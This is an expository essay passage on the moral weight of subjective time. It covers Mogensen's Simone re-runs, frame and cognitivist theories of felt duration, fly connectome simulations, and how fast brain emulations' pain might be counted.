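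Other objections concern how the computer works, not what it computes. The blog post *biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) describes a paper arguing that brains mix discrete and continuous computing and have no clean division between software and hardware. If so, there may be no separate program for an emulation to copy. As Campero and colleagues explain, integrated information theory applies to the physical connections between a computer's parts, not the connections between the neurons it simulates, and some of its supporters conclude that digital computers can't be conscious. On that view, we can't multiply the theory's figure of about ten human experiences a second by 1,000 to get the emulation's figure.

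### How far brain simulation has got

Existing simulations fall far short of the emulation at the lamp. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a detailed model of a worm, its body and its surroundings that simulates only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. Fruit flies have far more neurons, but researchers have mapped the connections between them. One model built from such a map, called a connectome, has 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million connections, though it treats the neurons very simply.

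In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a model of the whole fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, on 12 Intel chips whose design imitates networks of neurons. The model ran orders of magnitude faster than simulations on conventional hardware. This compares simulations with each other rather than with a living fly, so it isn't a speed-up factor in the sense used here.

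The chips' advantage was greater when fewer neurons were firing. If a machine starts each step as soon as it finishes the last, a simulated second with little firing can take less clock time than one with more. An emulation's speed-up factor would then change from moment to moment without the emulation noticing. If severe pain involved more firing than calm, a simulated second of pain would take longer by the clock.

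*FPGAFly* (2026) fits a connectome of 166,700 neurons onto one reconfigurable chip. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) adds the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds, as in the example above.

*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* says that researchers can now simulate the neurons of a whole hemisphere of a mammal's brain, although this takes a massive amount of computation. Smaller simulations can already run faster than the living brain. *FPGAFly* cites a system that runs a model of a small circuit from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, 20 times faster than real time. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, it would make 200,000 updates per clock second. The emulation at the lamp runs 50 times faster than that system and simulates a whole human brain.

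None of this work shows that the simulations are conscious. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* builds on a fly model in which researchers set the connection strength so that a sugar signal would activate a neuron that moves the mouthparts. A model can do this without tasting anything. The maps are also incomplete. Kenyon cells, which flies use for learning, have an average of 36.6 outgoing connections in the newer map, compared with about 200 in an earlier one, and the simulation doesn't correct for the difference. So even someone certain that flies are conscious, and that a faithful copy of a fly's brain would be too, has no good reason yet to count experiences in these models.

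## Whether the same life run faster contains the same experience

Suppose a faithful emulation is conscious, and an operator runs the same hour of its life twice, once at human speed and once at double speed. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, claim that both runs contain the same quantity and quality of experience. They take subjective duration to be clock time multiplied by the speed of the computation. The run at human speed takes an hour, which gives 1 × 1 = 1 subjective hour, and the run at double speed takes half an hour, which gives ½ × 2 = 1.

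They tentatively suggest that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once, but that running it faster doesn't add any. Tomasik gave a simple version of the claim about speed in an online discussion in 2012. If an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, he said, running those steps matters equally however fast they go.

Most of the ways of counting experiences discussed so far give the same number for both runs. Each waking period and each instant in the slow run corresponds to one in the fast run, and so does each perceptual frame if frames get shorter as the brain speeds up. The disagreement is about whether the slow run contains more experience because it lasts longer by the clock, and whether its pains are therefore worse.

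### Simone's re-runs

Mogensen examines this question with an imaginary woman, Simone. Tiny probes record everything her nervous system does from birth to death, down to the level of molecules. After she dies, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times, on hardware set to different speeds. One run finishes in less than an hour and another takes decades. If Simone lived to 80, a one-hour run goes about 700,000 times as fast as her life did, and an hour-long toothache lasts about five milliseconds.

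Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that each run creates a new person who has all of Simone's experiences. He also assumes that slower hardware stretches those experiences rather than putting unconscious gaps between them. He then asks whether the runs are equally good for the people they create, counting only the part of their welfare that depends on how their lives feel.

That restriction matters because speed might make little difference to other parts of welfare. A reader of Mogensen's argument imagined two people who want the same things, such as a marriage, children and less suffering in the world. Both get them over the same years, but one person's experience runs twice as fast. If welfare consists in getting what we want, the faster person may be hardly any better off.

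Many people find it obvious that Simone's life feels equally good in every run. If it does, clock time can't be what matters, because it varies enormously between the runs. Mogensen accepts that felt duration would then be a plausible explanation of why the runs are equally good, but he sees no good reason to believe that they are. The two arguments he considers for their equality are that Simone couldn't tell the runs apart and that they all carry out the same computation.

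### Whether Simone could tell

In *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), Vacchablogga defends the principle behind the argument that Simone couldn't tell. The principle is that two experiences are equally good or bad in themselves if they feel exactly the same. Vacchablogga compares five minutes of pain with ten minutes of the same pain during which time seems to pass twice as fast, and concludes that the two are equally bad because they feel the same.

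To apply this to a whole life, we need to know when two long experiences are the same from the inside. We have to ask, at each moment, whether anything the subject is then experiencing would let her know which one she is having. Comparing only the impressions they leave at the end isn't enough. Mogensen compares six minutes of pain with one minute of pain that comes with false memories of the previous five. In the last minute, neither sufferer can tell which of these she is having, but the six minutes are clearly worse. Earlier on, each could probably have told easily.

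We also have to decide which moments of the two runs to compare, and this choice raises the circularity mentioned earlier. If we compare them at the same clock time, the runs are easy to tell apart, because after thirty minutes Simone is 40 years old in the one-hour run and a newborn in the 80-year run.

If we line them up by Simone's age, meaning simulated time, they are indistinguishable. Each rule assumes the conclusion it was supposed to support.

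We could avoid choosing a correct way to match moments by calling two experiences indistinguishable if some one-to-one matching of their moments leaves the subject unable to ever tell matched moments apart. Simone's runs meet this condition because matching by age works, and we don't have to claim that it is the correct matching.

### One second of pain and two

Mogensen rejects this version with his example of the forgetful mind whose steady pain lasts either one second or two. The function *f*(*t*) = 2*t* matches the instants of the two pains, and the mind's experience is the same at every matched pair. (Its poor memory is important here. With a better one, it might know after a second and a half that the pain had already lasted more than a second.)

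The two pains are therefore indistinguishable under the "any matching" definition. If indistinguishable pains are equally bad, two seconds of this pain are no worse than one. Mogensen thinks two seconds must be worse, because the longer pain is just like the shorter one at every point but lasts twice as long.

*Subjective Duration* (Geoffrey Lee, 2013) gives a similar example involving an ordinary person instead of a mind with almost no memory. It pairs each time *t* in a 5-minute pain with time 3*t* in an equally intense 15-minute pain. If any pairing were enough to make two pains equally bad, a steady headache that lasted three times as long would be no worse.

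These examples refute the "any matching" version of the argument. It is less clear whether they apply to the emulation, because nothing in them runs faster or slower. Suppose the pain depends on a neuron that fires 100 times a second. It fires 100 times during the one-second pain and 200 times during the two-second pain, so the longer pain involves twice as much brain activity as well as twice as much clock time.

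Bostrom and Shulman would therefore agree with Mogensen that the two-second pain is worse. Their formula gives 1 × 1 = 1 subjective second for the shorter pain and 2 × 1 = 2 for the longer. The longer pain is worse whether pain is measured by the clock or by brain activity, so the example can't show which measure is right.

The example would resemble Simone's case if the one-second pain ran at half speed, so that the neuron's 100 firings took two seconds. Mogensen's reasoning would still apply, since the slowed pain matches the original at every point and lasts twice as long. But the dispute is about whether a slowed pain is worse. Our confidence about his original example may come from the extra brain activity, which the slowed pain doesn't have.

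Lee describes a case in which only the brain activity speeds up. You have to choose between two equally intense pains, each lasting an hour, and during one of them your neural processing runs at twice its normal speed. He thinks common sense favours the hour at normal speed, because the other would feel just like two hours of pain.

| Comparison | Clock time | Brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Mogensen's one-second and two-second pains | doubles | doubles |
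| One of Simone's pains, run at half speed | doubles | stays the same |
| Lee's hour of pain with a faster brain | stays the same | doubles |

If Lee is right about common sense, people intuitively judge experience by brain activity in the case where only brain activity changes. But he doesn't cite a survey of people's reactions to the case, and he rejects the explanation that makes those reactions seem reasonable.

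### Matching events instead of instants

Someone who still wants to argue that Simone couldn't tell the runs apart could use a stricter matching rule. It would pair events in her brain instead of instants in her life, so that each neuron firing in one run has a partner in the other, and the causes of each firing are paired too. Simone's runs pass this test at any speed, but Mogensen's two pains fail it because 100 firings can't be paired one-to-one with 200. So the rule treats Simone's runs as alike without implying that two seconds of pain are no worse than one.

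Mogensen could object that this is just the simulated-time rule again. The objection is only partly fair, because the new rule describes a physical relation between the runs without referring to how long anything feels. But the rule establishes only that the runs are alike in everything except speed, which someone who thinks a slower pain is worse already accepts.

Lee draws a different lesson from matching. He thinks that a long experience is just a series of very short ones, and that how long it lasts by the clock isn't part of how it feels. If so, 15 minutes of steady pain feels the same as 5 minutes of it, since every moment of one has an identical counterpart in the other. He adds that the same would follow if each short experience lasted a millisecond instead of an instant.

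The same reasoning counts against measuring pain by how fast time seems to pass. Lee imagines two people in equally intense pain for the same five minutes, although time seems to pass much faster for one of them. Their pains match at every moment, so arguably the pains don't differ. The person for whom time seems to pass slowly might have more thoughts during the five minutes and might feel afterwards that the pain lasted longer, but these aren't differences in the pain itself.

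Lee accepts this conclusion, although he calls it seemingly paradoxical. He admits that it threatens our reasons for preferring shorter pains, and that hedonists would have no straightforward way to add up pleasure and pain. Most people will be more confident that 15 minutes of pain is worse than 5 minutes than they are in any theory of how experience is put together. They can treat Lee's result as a sign that we can't work out the amount of pain by comparing moments. In that case, the argument that Simone couldn't tell fails too, because it relies on the same kind of comparison.

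### The same computation

The other argument is that every run of Simone's life carries out the same computation. Like the argument that pauses can't matter, it relies on standard models of computation, such as the Turing machine, which leave out how long each step takes. If minds are computations of this kind, the argument goes, how long a run takes can't affect what Simone's life is like or how good it is.

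Mogensen replies that the model leaves out time, and that the argument mistakes this omission for a fact about the mind. Similarly, a road map that doesn't mark hills gives us no reason to think every route is equally tiring. Critics of computational theories of the mind have long objected to this omission, because thinking happens in real time and a full theory should explain how it unfolds. Defenders answered that they could add assumptions about how long each operation takes in the brain. Experience also unfolds in time, so Mogensen thinks we should presume that a model without time is also an incomplete account of experience.

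This is a good reply to the argument from Turing machines, but an incomplete model may still include everything that matters for a particular purpose. The road map also omits the colour of the tarmac, which makes no difference to how tiring a route is. Mogensen's reply leaves open whether the time a run takes matters to the experience, as hills matter to how tiring a route is, or is irrelevant, like the colour of the tarmac.

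Some philosophers hold that an experience must have the temporal features it presents, so that an experience of change must itself change. Mogensen gives Phillips as an example. If this applied strictly to duration, hearing a two-second note would take two seconds by the clock. A version of Simone running 1,000 times faster would get through the note in two milliseconds, so she couldn't have the same experience as the original. That would undermine the assumption that all the runs contain the same experiences. Mogensen calls the view controversial and doesn't rely on it.

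A reader replied to his argument with a case that doesn't mention computation. Two physically identical brains go through the same events, but one does so twice as fast, with signals that travel at twice the speed and half as much time between firings. The reader thought any plausible theory should imply that the two brains have the same total pleasure and pain over their whole periods. Perhaps no real brain could speed up so evenly, but the reader didn't think the right theory of consciousness should depend on that.

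Mogensen responded that we can call the events in the two brains "the same" only if we describe them without their timing, and that such a description is another model that leaves time out. This is a fair answer to someone who infers from the description that the brains fare equally well. It doesn't answer someone who takes all the timings into account and still judges that they fare equally well. Mogensen didn't claim to have shown that this judgement is false, only that the computational argument doesn't support it.

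### A life lived in a few minutes

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics written partly in answer to Mogensen, looks for other support and first argues that experience has to keep pace with the brain. Suppose someone slowed every process in your brain while you were talking to a friend. If your experience didn't slow too, you would experience the conversation before your brain had taken part in it, which is absurd. So the slowed brain has the same experiences, spread over more clock time. This supports Bostrom and Shulman's claim about the quality of experience, but not their claim about its quantity.

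To examine the quantity of experience, the thesis borrows a scene from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. In the thesis's version, someone lifts a headset off you and you remember that you are in an arcade. Your whole life so far has been a game that ran your brain very fast and took a few minutes. The thesis compares this with two other games that take the same few minutes. One is an ordinary game that is as enjoyable, on average, as your life was. The other gives you false memories of having lived your whole life.

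Measured by clock time, the life you lived in the arcade contains no more good and bad than the ordinary game. It also leaves you with the same impression as the false memories. Yet it seems to matter far more than either. The thesis can't easily explain this, because we can't point to any single moment whose value the clock measure gets wrong.

In the fast game, your brain went through decades' worth of activity, while in the other two it went through only minutes' worth. This distinguishes a fast life from a false memory of one, but it doesn't explain why the difference should matter.

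### If clock time counts

At 1,000 times human speed, a 70-year life takes about 26 days, slightly less than the month-long life that von Baer imagined. If clock time is the right measure, an emulation that lived through a childhood, a career and an old age at that speed would have only as much pleasure as a human has in 26 equally pleasant days. The same life run at human speed would contain 1,000 times as much.

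Slowing down a painful simulation would also make it worse. Suppose an emulation has a toothache for one simulated hour. The toothache lasts one hour by the clock at human speed, ten hours at a tenth of human speed, and 3.6 seconds at 1,000 times human speed. If the emulation's surroundings are simulated along with it, it has the same thoughts in each run and gives the same report afterwards. The operator would therefore be able to reduce the pain by speeding up the simulation, though the emulation could never notice the difference.

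If experience were measured by clock time, an operator could change whether an emulation's day was good or bad overall. Suppose the day contains ten simulated hours of pain and one simulated hour of pleasure, and that an hour of pleasure exactly offsets an hour of pain. The operator runs the painful hours ten times faster than human speed and the pleasant hour ten times slower. By the clock, the day now contains one hour of pain and ten hours of pleasure. But the emulation has felt, thought and remembered the same things as before, so it is hard to believe that the operator has done it any good.

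Someone who prefers clock time can reply that we are sometimes wrong about how much we have suffered. Mogensen gives the example of a woman who has six minutes of pain and always believes it was five. But her brain was also active for the extra minute, so measuring by brain activity gives the same answer as measuring by the clock, as it did for the one-second and two-second pains. Her case therefore doesn't show that a difference in speed alone can matter.

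### If processing counts

If we measure experience by the amount of processing instead, the emulation at the lamp has 1,000 times as much experience per second as the human. If its toothache went untreated for an hour, it would suffer 1,000 hours of pain, or nearly six weeks. A doctor who could relieve either the emulation or 999 humans with equally bad toothache during that hour would prevent more pain by choosing the emulation. An emulation running at a thousandth of human speed could be in agony for a calendar year and suffer less than nine hours' worth of pain.

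In the passage that Tomasik quotes, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how long an uploaded mind sentenced to four years should spend in prison. If the mind runs at 1,000 times human speed, four years by the clock would be 4,000 years for the prisoner. Four years as the prisoner experiences them would pass in about 35 hours, which might not satisfy the victims.

The thesis describes a more extreme choice, between one second of ordinary agony and half a second of equally intense agony that contains a million subjective years. The second option is half as bad as the first if measured by clock time, but more than 30 trillion times worse if measured by processing, assuming a faster brain produces the million years. The thesis does not accept choosing the million years over the ordinary second, even without a principle to justify rejecting it.

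Anyone who measures experience by processing has to choose what to count, such as firings, signals or program updates. The choice hardly matters for two runs of the same emulation, because Simone's brain goes through the same firings and signals in every run. Program updates are an exception, since their number depends on the time step. The choice becomes important when we compare different kinds of mind.

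One possible unit is the firing of a neuron. Tomasik quotes estimates from a theoretical model in which a mouse's neurons fire an average of 6.18 times a second and a human's 1.68 times. If we weighted pain by these rates, a second of a mouse's pain would count 3.7 times as much as a second of ours. But these rates are per neuron, and a human has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse. If we counted all the firings in each brain, a second of our pain would count hundreds of times as much as a second of a mouse's.

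Someone in the same discussion asked whether a brain with twice as many neurons would produce twice as much welfare. Tomasik thought extra processing counts only if it adds to the mind's awareness of its own feelings as good or bad. This criterion would exclude most of what a brain does, but to apply it we would need to know which processing produces that awareness in a mouse, a fly or a computer.

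Information has one advantage as a unit of experience, which is that it applies to both brains and computers. Lee allows that it is one interesting way to measure how much experience someone has, but he doesn't think it measures how much pain they have had. He also points out that hearing picks up much finer details of timing than sight does, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in what we hear. Closing our eyes greatly reduces the information reaching consciousness, but it doesn't make time speed up.

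The amount of conscious thought is no easier to measure. Mogensen doubts that it has natural units, and likens comparing it between very different minds to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. So people who measure experience by the amount of processing can say that the emulation at the lamp has 1,000 times as much experience in the second as the human whose brain it copies, but they have no comparable figure for the fly.

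## Whether more moments make a pain worse

Even if the fly at the lamp has four times as many moments in the second as the human, and both are in equally intense pain throughout, it doesn't follow that the fly's pain is worse. Mogensen denies that a pain is worse because it feels longer, if it is no more intense, lasts no longer by the clock and doesn't differ in any other way that matters.

He asks what it means for an experience to feel longer, because people ordinarily understand this poorly. Merino-Rajme (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of someone who is having a wonderful time at a party when a friend says it's time to go. Such a person would say that the evening flew by. Some psychologists suspect that people in cases like this just discover that it is later than they thought and infer that time went quickly. If so, the evening needn't have felt fast while it was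 going on.

Mogensen takes the theories of felt duration he finds most plausible and asks whether what each describes is worth caring about. He admits that he can't rule out a better theory, and challenges people who think felt duration matters to produce one.

### Fast thoughts and slow emergencies

A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, although it took a few seconds. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips attribute such reports to faster thinking. On their account, we notice how our thoughts line up in time with events around us. If someone has twenty thoughts while a wall falls, instead of the usual two, the wall seems to fall slowly. Mogensen calls this theory cognitivism.

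Phillips seems to think we are directly aware of our thoughts speeding up. Arstila thinks we notice it through what we do, for example because we can shift our attention or start a new action more often than usual. Most survivors in one set of interviews said their thoughts had sped up. Arstila finds this credible because people in emergencies often save their own lives with a complicated series of actions.

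The free-fall experiment by Chess Stetson and his colleagues, described earlier, is consistent with cognitivism, since thought can speed up while vision stays the same. Arstila, whom Mogensen quotes, says that the people who fell had no more "snapshots" than usual but felt that they had longer to examine each one. The experiment tested only their sight, so it can't show whether he is right.

Suppose two people have the same toothache for the same minute, and one of them has five times as many thoughts during it. According to cognitivism, the minute may feel longer to her. Mogensen thinks this doesn't in itself make her pain worse. Her extra thoughts might make it worse indirectly, if she dwells on the pain or expects it to grow. But then they would make it more intense, and his question is about pains of equal intensity. It's also unclear whether the indirect effect would make the pain better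 or worse, since someone who can shift her attention faster might attend to the pain more or less.

One objection is that pain sounds unimportant too if we describe it only as neurons firing. If we learned that pain is the firing of certain neurons, we would conclude that the firing matters, not that pain doesn't. Perhaps, in the same way, if felt duration is the speed of thought, we should conclude that the speed of thought matters. Mogensen replies that we know well what pain is like before we hear any theory of it, but we turned to a theory of felt duration because we had only a hazy idea of it. If the theory describes something unimportant, that hazy idea may have misled us about how much felt duration matters.

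Someone's memory of lying awake in pain is weak evidence that the pain was worse because time seemed to drag, though she may feel that she has a clear grasp of felt duration. Such a night is usually bad in other ways too, since the pain lasts for hours by the clock and there is little to distract her from it.

Cognitivism also makes it hard to compare species, because it needs a unit for amounts of thought. Psychologists often measure working memory in chunks, items that a person handles as a whole, such as the word "apple" or the number 1492. Mogensen points out that psychologists haven't agreed on a precise definition of a chunk even for humans. We can't say how many chunks a fly processes per second, and we can't use its flicker limit to find out, because that measures the speed of its vision rather than its thought.

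The emulation is easier to compare with the brain it copies, because it has the same thoughts 1,000 times faster. But under cognitivism, how long something seems to last depends on how fast thoughts occur relative to outside events. If the emulation watches the real lamp, the lamp seems very slow. If it lives in a simulated world that runs at its own speed, nothing seems slow, and its toothache should feel no longer than an ordinary one. It would be strange if the toothache became 1,000 times worse whenever the emulation looked out at the real world.

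### Felt duration as a number of frames

In *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration*, Merino-Rajme (2014) bases felt duration on perceptual frames, which she calls quanta. Each quantum feels one unit long. A long event's felt duration is the number of quanta it fills, and a very short event's is the fraction of a quantum it seems to take up. At ten quanta a second, a three-second chord would feel 30 units long, and a click that seemed to take up half a quantum would feel half a unit long.

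Merino-Rajme thinks we keep rough track of the number of quanta, much as we can estimate at a glance how many people are in a crowded room. Mogensen doubts this, because most of us aren't aware of any frames. He suggests the theory could do without the tracking. On that version, a mind that has more frames per second lives through more units of felt time, whether or not it notices. If our frame rate rose, we might find out indirectly, by starting to see details that are usually a blur, such as a fly adjusting its course in flight.

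Merino-Rajme's later paper, *The Fragmentation of Felt Time*, suggests that attention matters as well. She asks why time flies when we are absorbed in music, even though following music requires us to experience time. She proposes that attentive engagement breaks felt time into fragments. So if someone with a toothache is absorbed in a concert, multiplying their frame rate by the concert's length may not be enough to work out how long the pain feels.

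Even if the frame theory is right about felt duration, we need a reason to think that the number of frames affects how bad a pain is. Treating more frames of pain as more pain leads to absurd comparisons with minds whose experience is continuous, as earlier sections explained. Mogensen therefore looks for something else about having more frames that could make a pain worse, and finds two possibilities.

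### Peaks that a slower mind would average out

A mind with shorter frames might feel brief peaks of pain that a mind with longer frames would blur together. Suppose the signals from a throbbing tooth alternate every 50 milliseconds between a level that would produce pain of intensity 2 and one that would produce pain of intensity 8. A mind with 50-millisecond frames could feel each level separately, while a mind with 100-millisecond frames might average them and feel a steady pain of intensity 5.

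If badness is proportional to intensity, the two pains are equally bad, because both have an average intensity of 5. But if badness rises with the square of intensity, a possibility mentioned earlier, the comparison is:

- alternating between 2 and 8: (2² + 8²) / 2 = (4 + 64) / 2 = 34
- constant 5: 5² = 25

The faster mind's pain is then 36% worse, although it lasts just as long by the clock.

Mogensen describes the averaging as pure conjecture. If the strongest signal in each frame determined how the whole frame felt, the slower mind would have a steady pain of intensity 8 and a badness of 64, and the faster mind would be better off.

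Even if slower minds average a pain's intensity over each frame, extra frames can make the pain only so much worse. Once the frames are short enough to capture the throbbing, shortening them further changes nothing. If intensity can't go above 10 and its average is 5, the worst possible pattern alternates between 0 and 10, which has an average badness of 50, compared with 25 for a constant 5. So more frames could at most double the badness of such a pain, and they would make no difference to a steady one.

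The extra moments would make no difference to the emulation's toothache, as long as its tooth is simulated too. The throbbing speeds up along with the brain, so each moment covers as much of it as before. The emulation could pick up extra peaks of pain only if the pain came from something outside the simulation, such as a sensor on a real machine.

### Gaps that a faster mind would fill

Alternatively, we might be unconscious for a moment between one frame and the next. We might not notice, because each burst of pain could present the state of the tooth over the last fraction of a second. If the periods covered by successive bursts overlapped, the tooth would seem to hurt without a break.

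Suppose each frame of a person's experience lasts 40 milliseconds and the gap after it lasts 60. She then has ten frames a second and is in pain for 400 milliseconds of each second. If her frame rate doubles and each frame still lasts 40 milliseconds, she is in pain for 800 milliseconds, which is surely worse. At 25 frames a second, the gaps disappear and she is in pain for the whole second, 2.5 times as long as at the start. A higher frame rate can't increase this further.

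In general, if frames last *x* milliseconds and gaps last *y*, pain fills *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time. The most it could fill is all of the time, so the largest possible increase is

(*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*

With *x* = 40 and *y* = 60, this is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Having four times as many frames couldn't give the fly four times as much pain as a human, because 40 frames of 40 milliseconds each would take 1.6 seconds.

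A thousandfold increase would need gaps 999 times as long as the frames. If humans have ten frames a second, each frame would last a tenth of a millisecond and each gap 99.9 milliseconds. We would then be conscious for less than a minute of a sixteen-hour waking day. With a millionfold increase, we would be conscious for about six hundredths of a second.

These figures depend on frames staying the same length when they come more often. Mogensen knows of no reason to think they do, especially across species. In a faithful emulation, frames should get shorter as the emulation runs faster. At 1,000 times human speed, each frame would last 0.04 milliseconds and each gap 0.06, so the emulation's 10,000 frames would add up to 400 milliseconds of pain, the same as the human's ten.

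A commenter on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* pointed out that the limit disappears if frames are instantaneous, like Ben's pains, and we count them. But the commenter doubted that we could identify any exact instant with a neuron's firing, which takes time. We would also still have no good way to compare Ben with Anna.

Mogensen's main criticism is that the explanation by gaps doesn't make felt duration important in itself. On that explanation, the person with more frames is worse off because she is in pain for more clock time. If he is right, felt duration could help us estimate how much clock time a pain fills, but clock time would still be what mattered.

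In an earlier version of his argument, Mogensen suggests that neither kind of duration may matter in itself. The length of a pain might normally be a sign of some deeper property that makes the pain bad. He doesn't say what this property is, but allows that experiences involving the same computation might share it. In that case, all the runs of Simone's life could be equally good even if he is right about felt duration.

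### The comparison with intensity

Schukraft defends the moral importance of felt duration by comparing it with intensity. Suppose the same electric shock hurts one person more than another. The stronger pain matters more morally, even though the current is the same. He asks why, if we go by how intense a pain feels, we shouldn't also go by how long it feels.

Mogensen answers that the comparison doesn't favour felt duration over clock time. The temperature of a hot stove is different from the intensity of the pain you feel when you touch it, just as the half-second your hand is on the stove is different from the ten minutes the burn hurts. The ten minutes matter more, but we can measure both by the clock. A parallel with felt duration would require us to care about how intense a pain seems instead of how intense it is, and it isn't clear that this makes sense.

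A defender of Schukraft can say that this objection doesn't make sense, because a pain's intensity counts as part of how the pain feels, and if its felt duration is also part of how it feels, that should count for the same reason. The comparison between duration and intensity can therefore still work, but only if pains have a felt duration as well as a felt intensity.

Lee argues that our experience has no felt length of its own. If it did, he says, an illusion that stretched one part of it should stretch everything else we were experiencing at the time. But an unexpected sound, like the unexpected picture described earlier, can seem to last longer without making a flickering light seem to slow down. A defender of felt length could reply that each sense has its own felt time, but would then have to say how many felt times there are and which one a toothache belongs to.

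Lee thinks the nearest thing to the felt length of a pain is how long it seems to have lasted when we look back on it. This is a poor measure of how bad the pain was. Suppose a dentist promises that, after an hour of agony, she will make you feel as if it had lasted a minute. You would have little reason to dread the hour any less. Your impression of its length might also change from one day to the next, or you might have no impression at all. Lee grants that his view has these difficulties but still holds it.

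Mogensen himself points out one advantage of measuring pain by its felt duration. People tend to feel that time passes slowly when they are suffering and quickly when they are happy. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld claims that intense happiness does not make up for equally intense suffering of the same length. If felt duration is what counts, this is easy to explain, because the suffering feels longer. But that is a reason to accept the view only if we already agree with Mayerfeld.

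### A defence based on the pace of the subject

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, the bioethics thesis that answers Mogensen's working paper, accepts cognitivism and rejects the frame theory. Suppose your frame rate rises fourfold during a one-minute conversation, but your thoughts and replies keep their normal pace. The thesis argues that you would experience the conversation in finer detail, but it wouldn't feel like four minutes. If it did, your experience would get ahead of the conversation, as in the thesis's example of the slowed brain. So a higher frame rate makes time feel longer only if thought speeds up as well.

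The thesis then questions Mogensen's judgement that the speed of thought doesn't matter. When we imagine thinking faster, we probably picture a racing mind, a familiar experience that makes little difference to a toothache. Suppose we speed up your thoughts one kind at a time. At some point your mind stops seeming to race, and the world seems to move in slow motion instead. According to the thesis, the thoughts we sped up at that point are the ones that make up you, the subject who has the other thoughts and the pains.

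On what the thesis calls the container view of well-being, pleasure and pain are good and bad in themselves, and people are the places where they happen. On the subject view, they are good or bad because they happen to someone. A person who holds this view can say that an hour of pain is worse for a faster mind because it happens to more of a subject.

The thesis expresses the difference with two integrals. Let *E*(*t*) be how good or bad an experience is at clock time *t*, and let *T*(*t*) be how far the subject's own stream of thought has got by then. The rate of that stream is *T*′(*t*). The totals are

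container view: ∫ *E*(*t*) d*t*

subject view: ∫ *E*(*t*) *T*′(*t*) d*t*

For the emulation, *T*′ is 1,000, so the two formulas give the same totals that clock time and simulated brain time gave earlier.

The thesis reports that Mogensen responded to this idea by asking why we should identify ourselves with our thoughts instead of our feelings, and it acknowledges that this is a serious objection. A creature with feelings but no thoughts would still seem to matter in a way that a machine with thoughts but no feelings would not. If we are our feelings, the speed of our thoughts doesn't change how much of a subject there is to feel the pain.

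The subject view also has trouble with a mind in which nothing changes. If someone's thoughts stopped while her pain continued, *T*′ would be zero and so would her total, even if she was in agony for a year. A defender could say that pain always requires an ongoing stream of thought, but this seems doubtful for very simple minds. The thesis lists unchanging mental states among its unsolved problems.

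Its other argument is about measurement. A brain run at half speed processes the same amount of a hormone over twice the time. We could get a larger figure by checking at regular intervals how much hormone was being processed and adding up the results, but this would count the same hormone several times. The thesis suggests that people who measure experience by the clock make a similar mistake.

This works if experience is like the hormone, something a brain gets through at a certain rate. But it might be more like the heat in a room. If two rooms are equally hot but one stays hot for twice as long, people who have to sit in them have a reason to prefer the one that cools sooner, however much activity goes on in each. The thesis raises the possibility that the level of happiness is more like a quality of experience than an amount of it. If pain is like that too, the comparison with hormones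 gives us no reason to prefer subjective time.

### How much weight to give felt duration

Schukraft put the chance that species differ in the pace of their experience by a morally relevant amount at about 70%. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen puts it at 10 to 30%, though he says that his view isn't very stable or well considered. His figure is lower because he doubts that a difference in pace matters morally, not because he is more doubtful than Schukraft that animals differ in pace.

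He concludes that we should give less weight than we otherwise might to the welfare of fast animals such as the pied flycatcher, and more to that of slow ones such as the leatherback turtle. He would also give much less weight to the welfare of fast digital minds, which would lower estimates of the digital share of future welfare.

For digital minds, the size of the reduction depends heavily on how we do the calculation. Mogensen's range is for animals, but suppose we apply its lower end to the emulation. There is then a 10% chance that a second of its pain counts as much as 1,000 seconds of ours, and a 90% chance that the two count the same. If we take a second of human pain as the unit, a second of the emulation's pain is worth, on average,

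0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9 units.

If we take a second of the emulation's pain as the unit instead, a second of human pain is worth

0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 0.9 units,

so a second of the emulation's pain is worth only about 1.1 seconds of ours. This is the problem that arose with the flycatcher's flicker limit, but the gap is far wider. Someone who is 90% sure that speed doesn't matter could still end up giving the emulation's pain about 100 times as much weight as a human's, just by choosing the human second as the unit.
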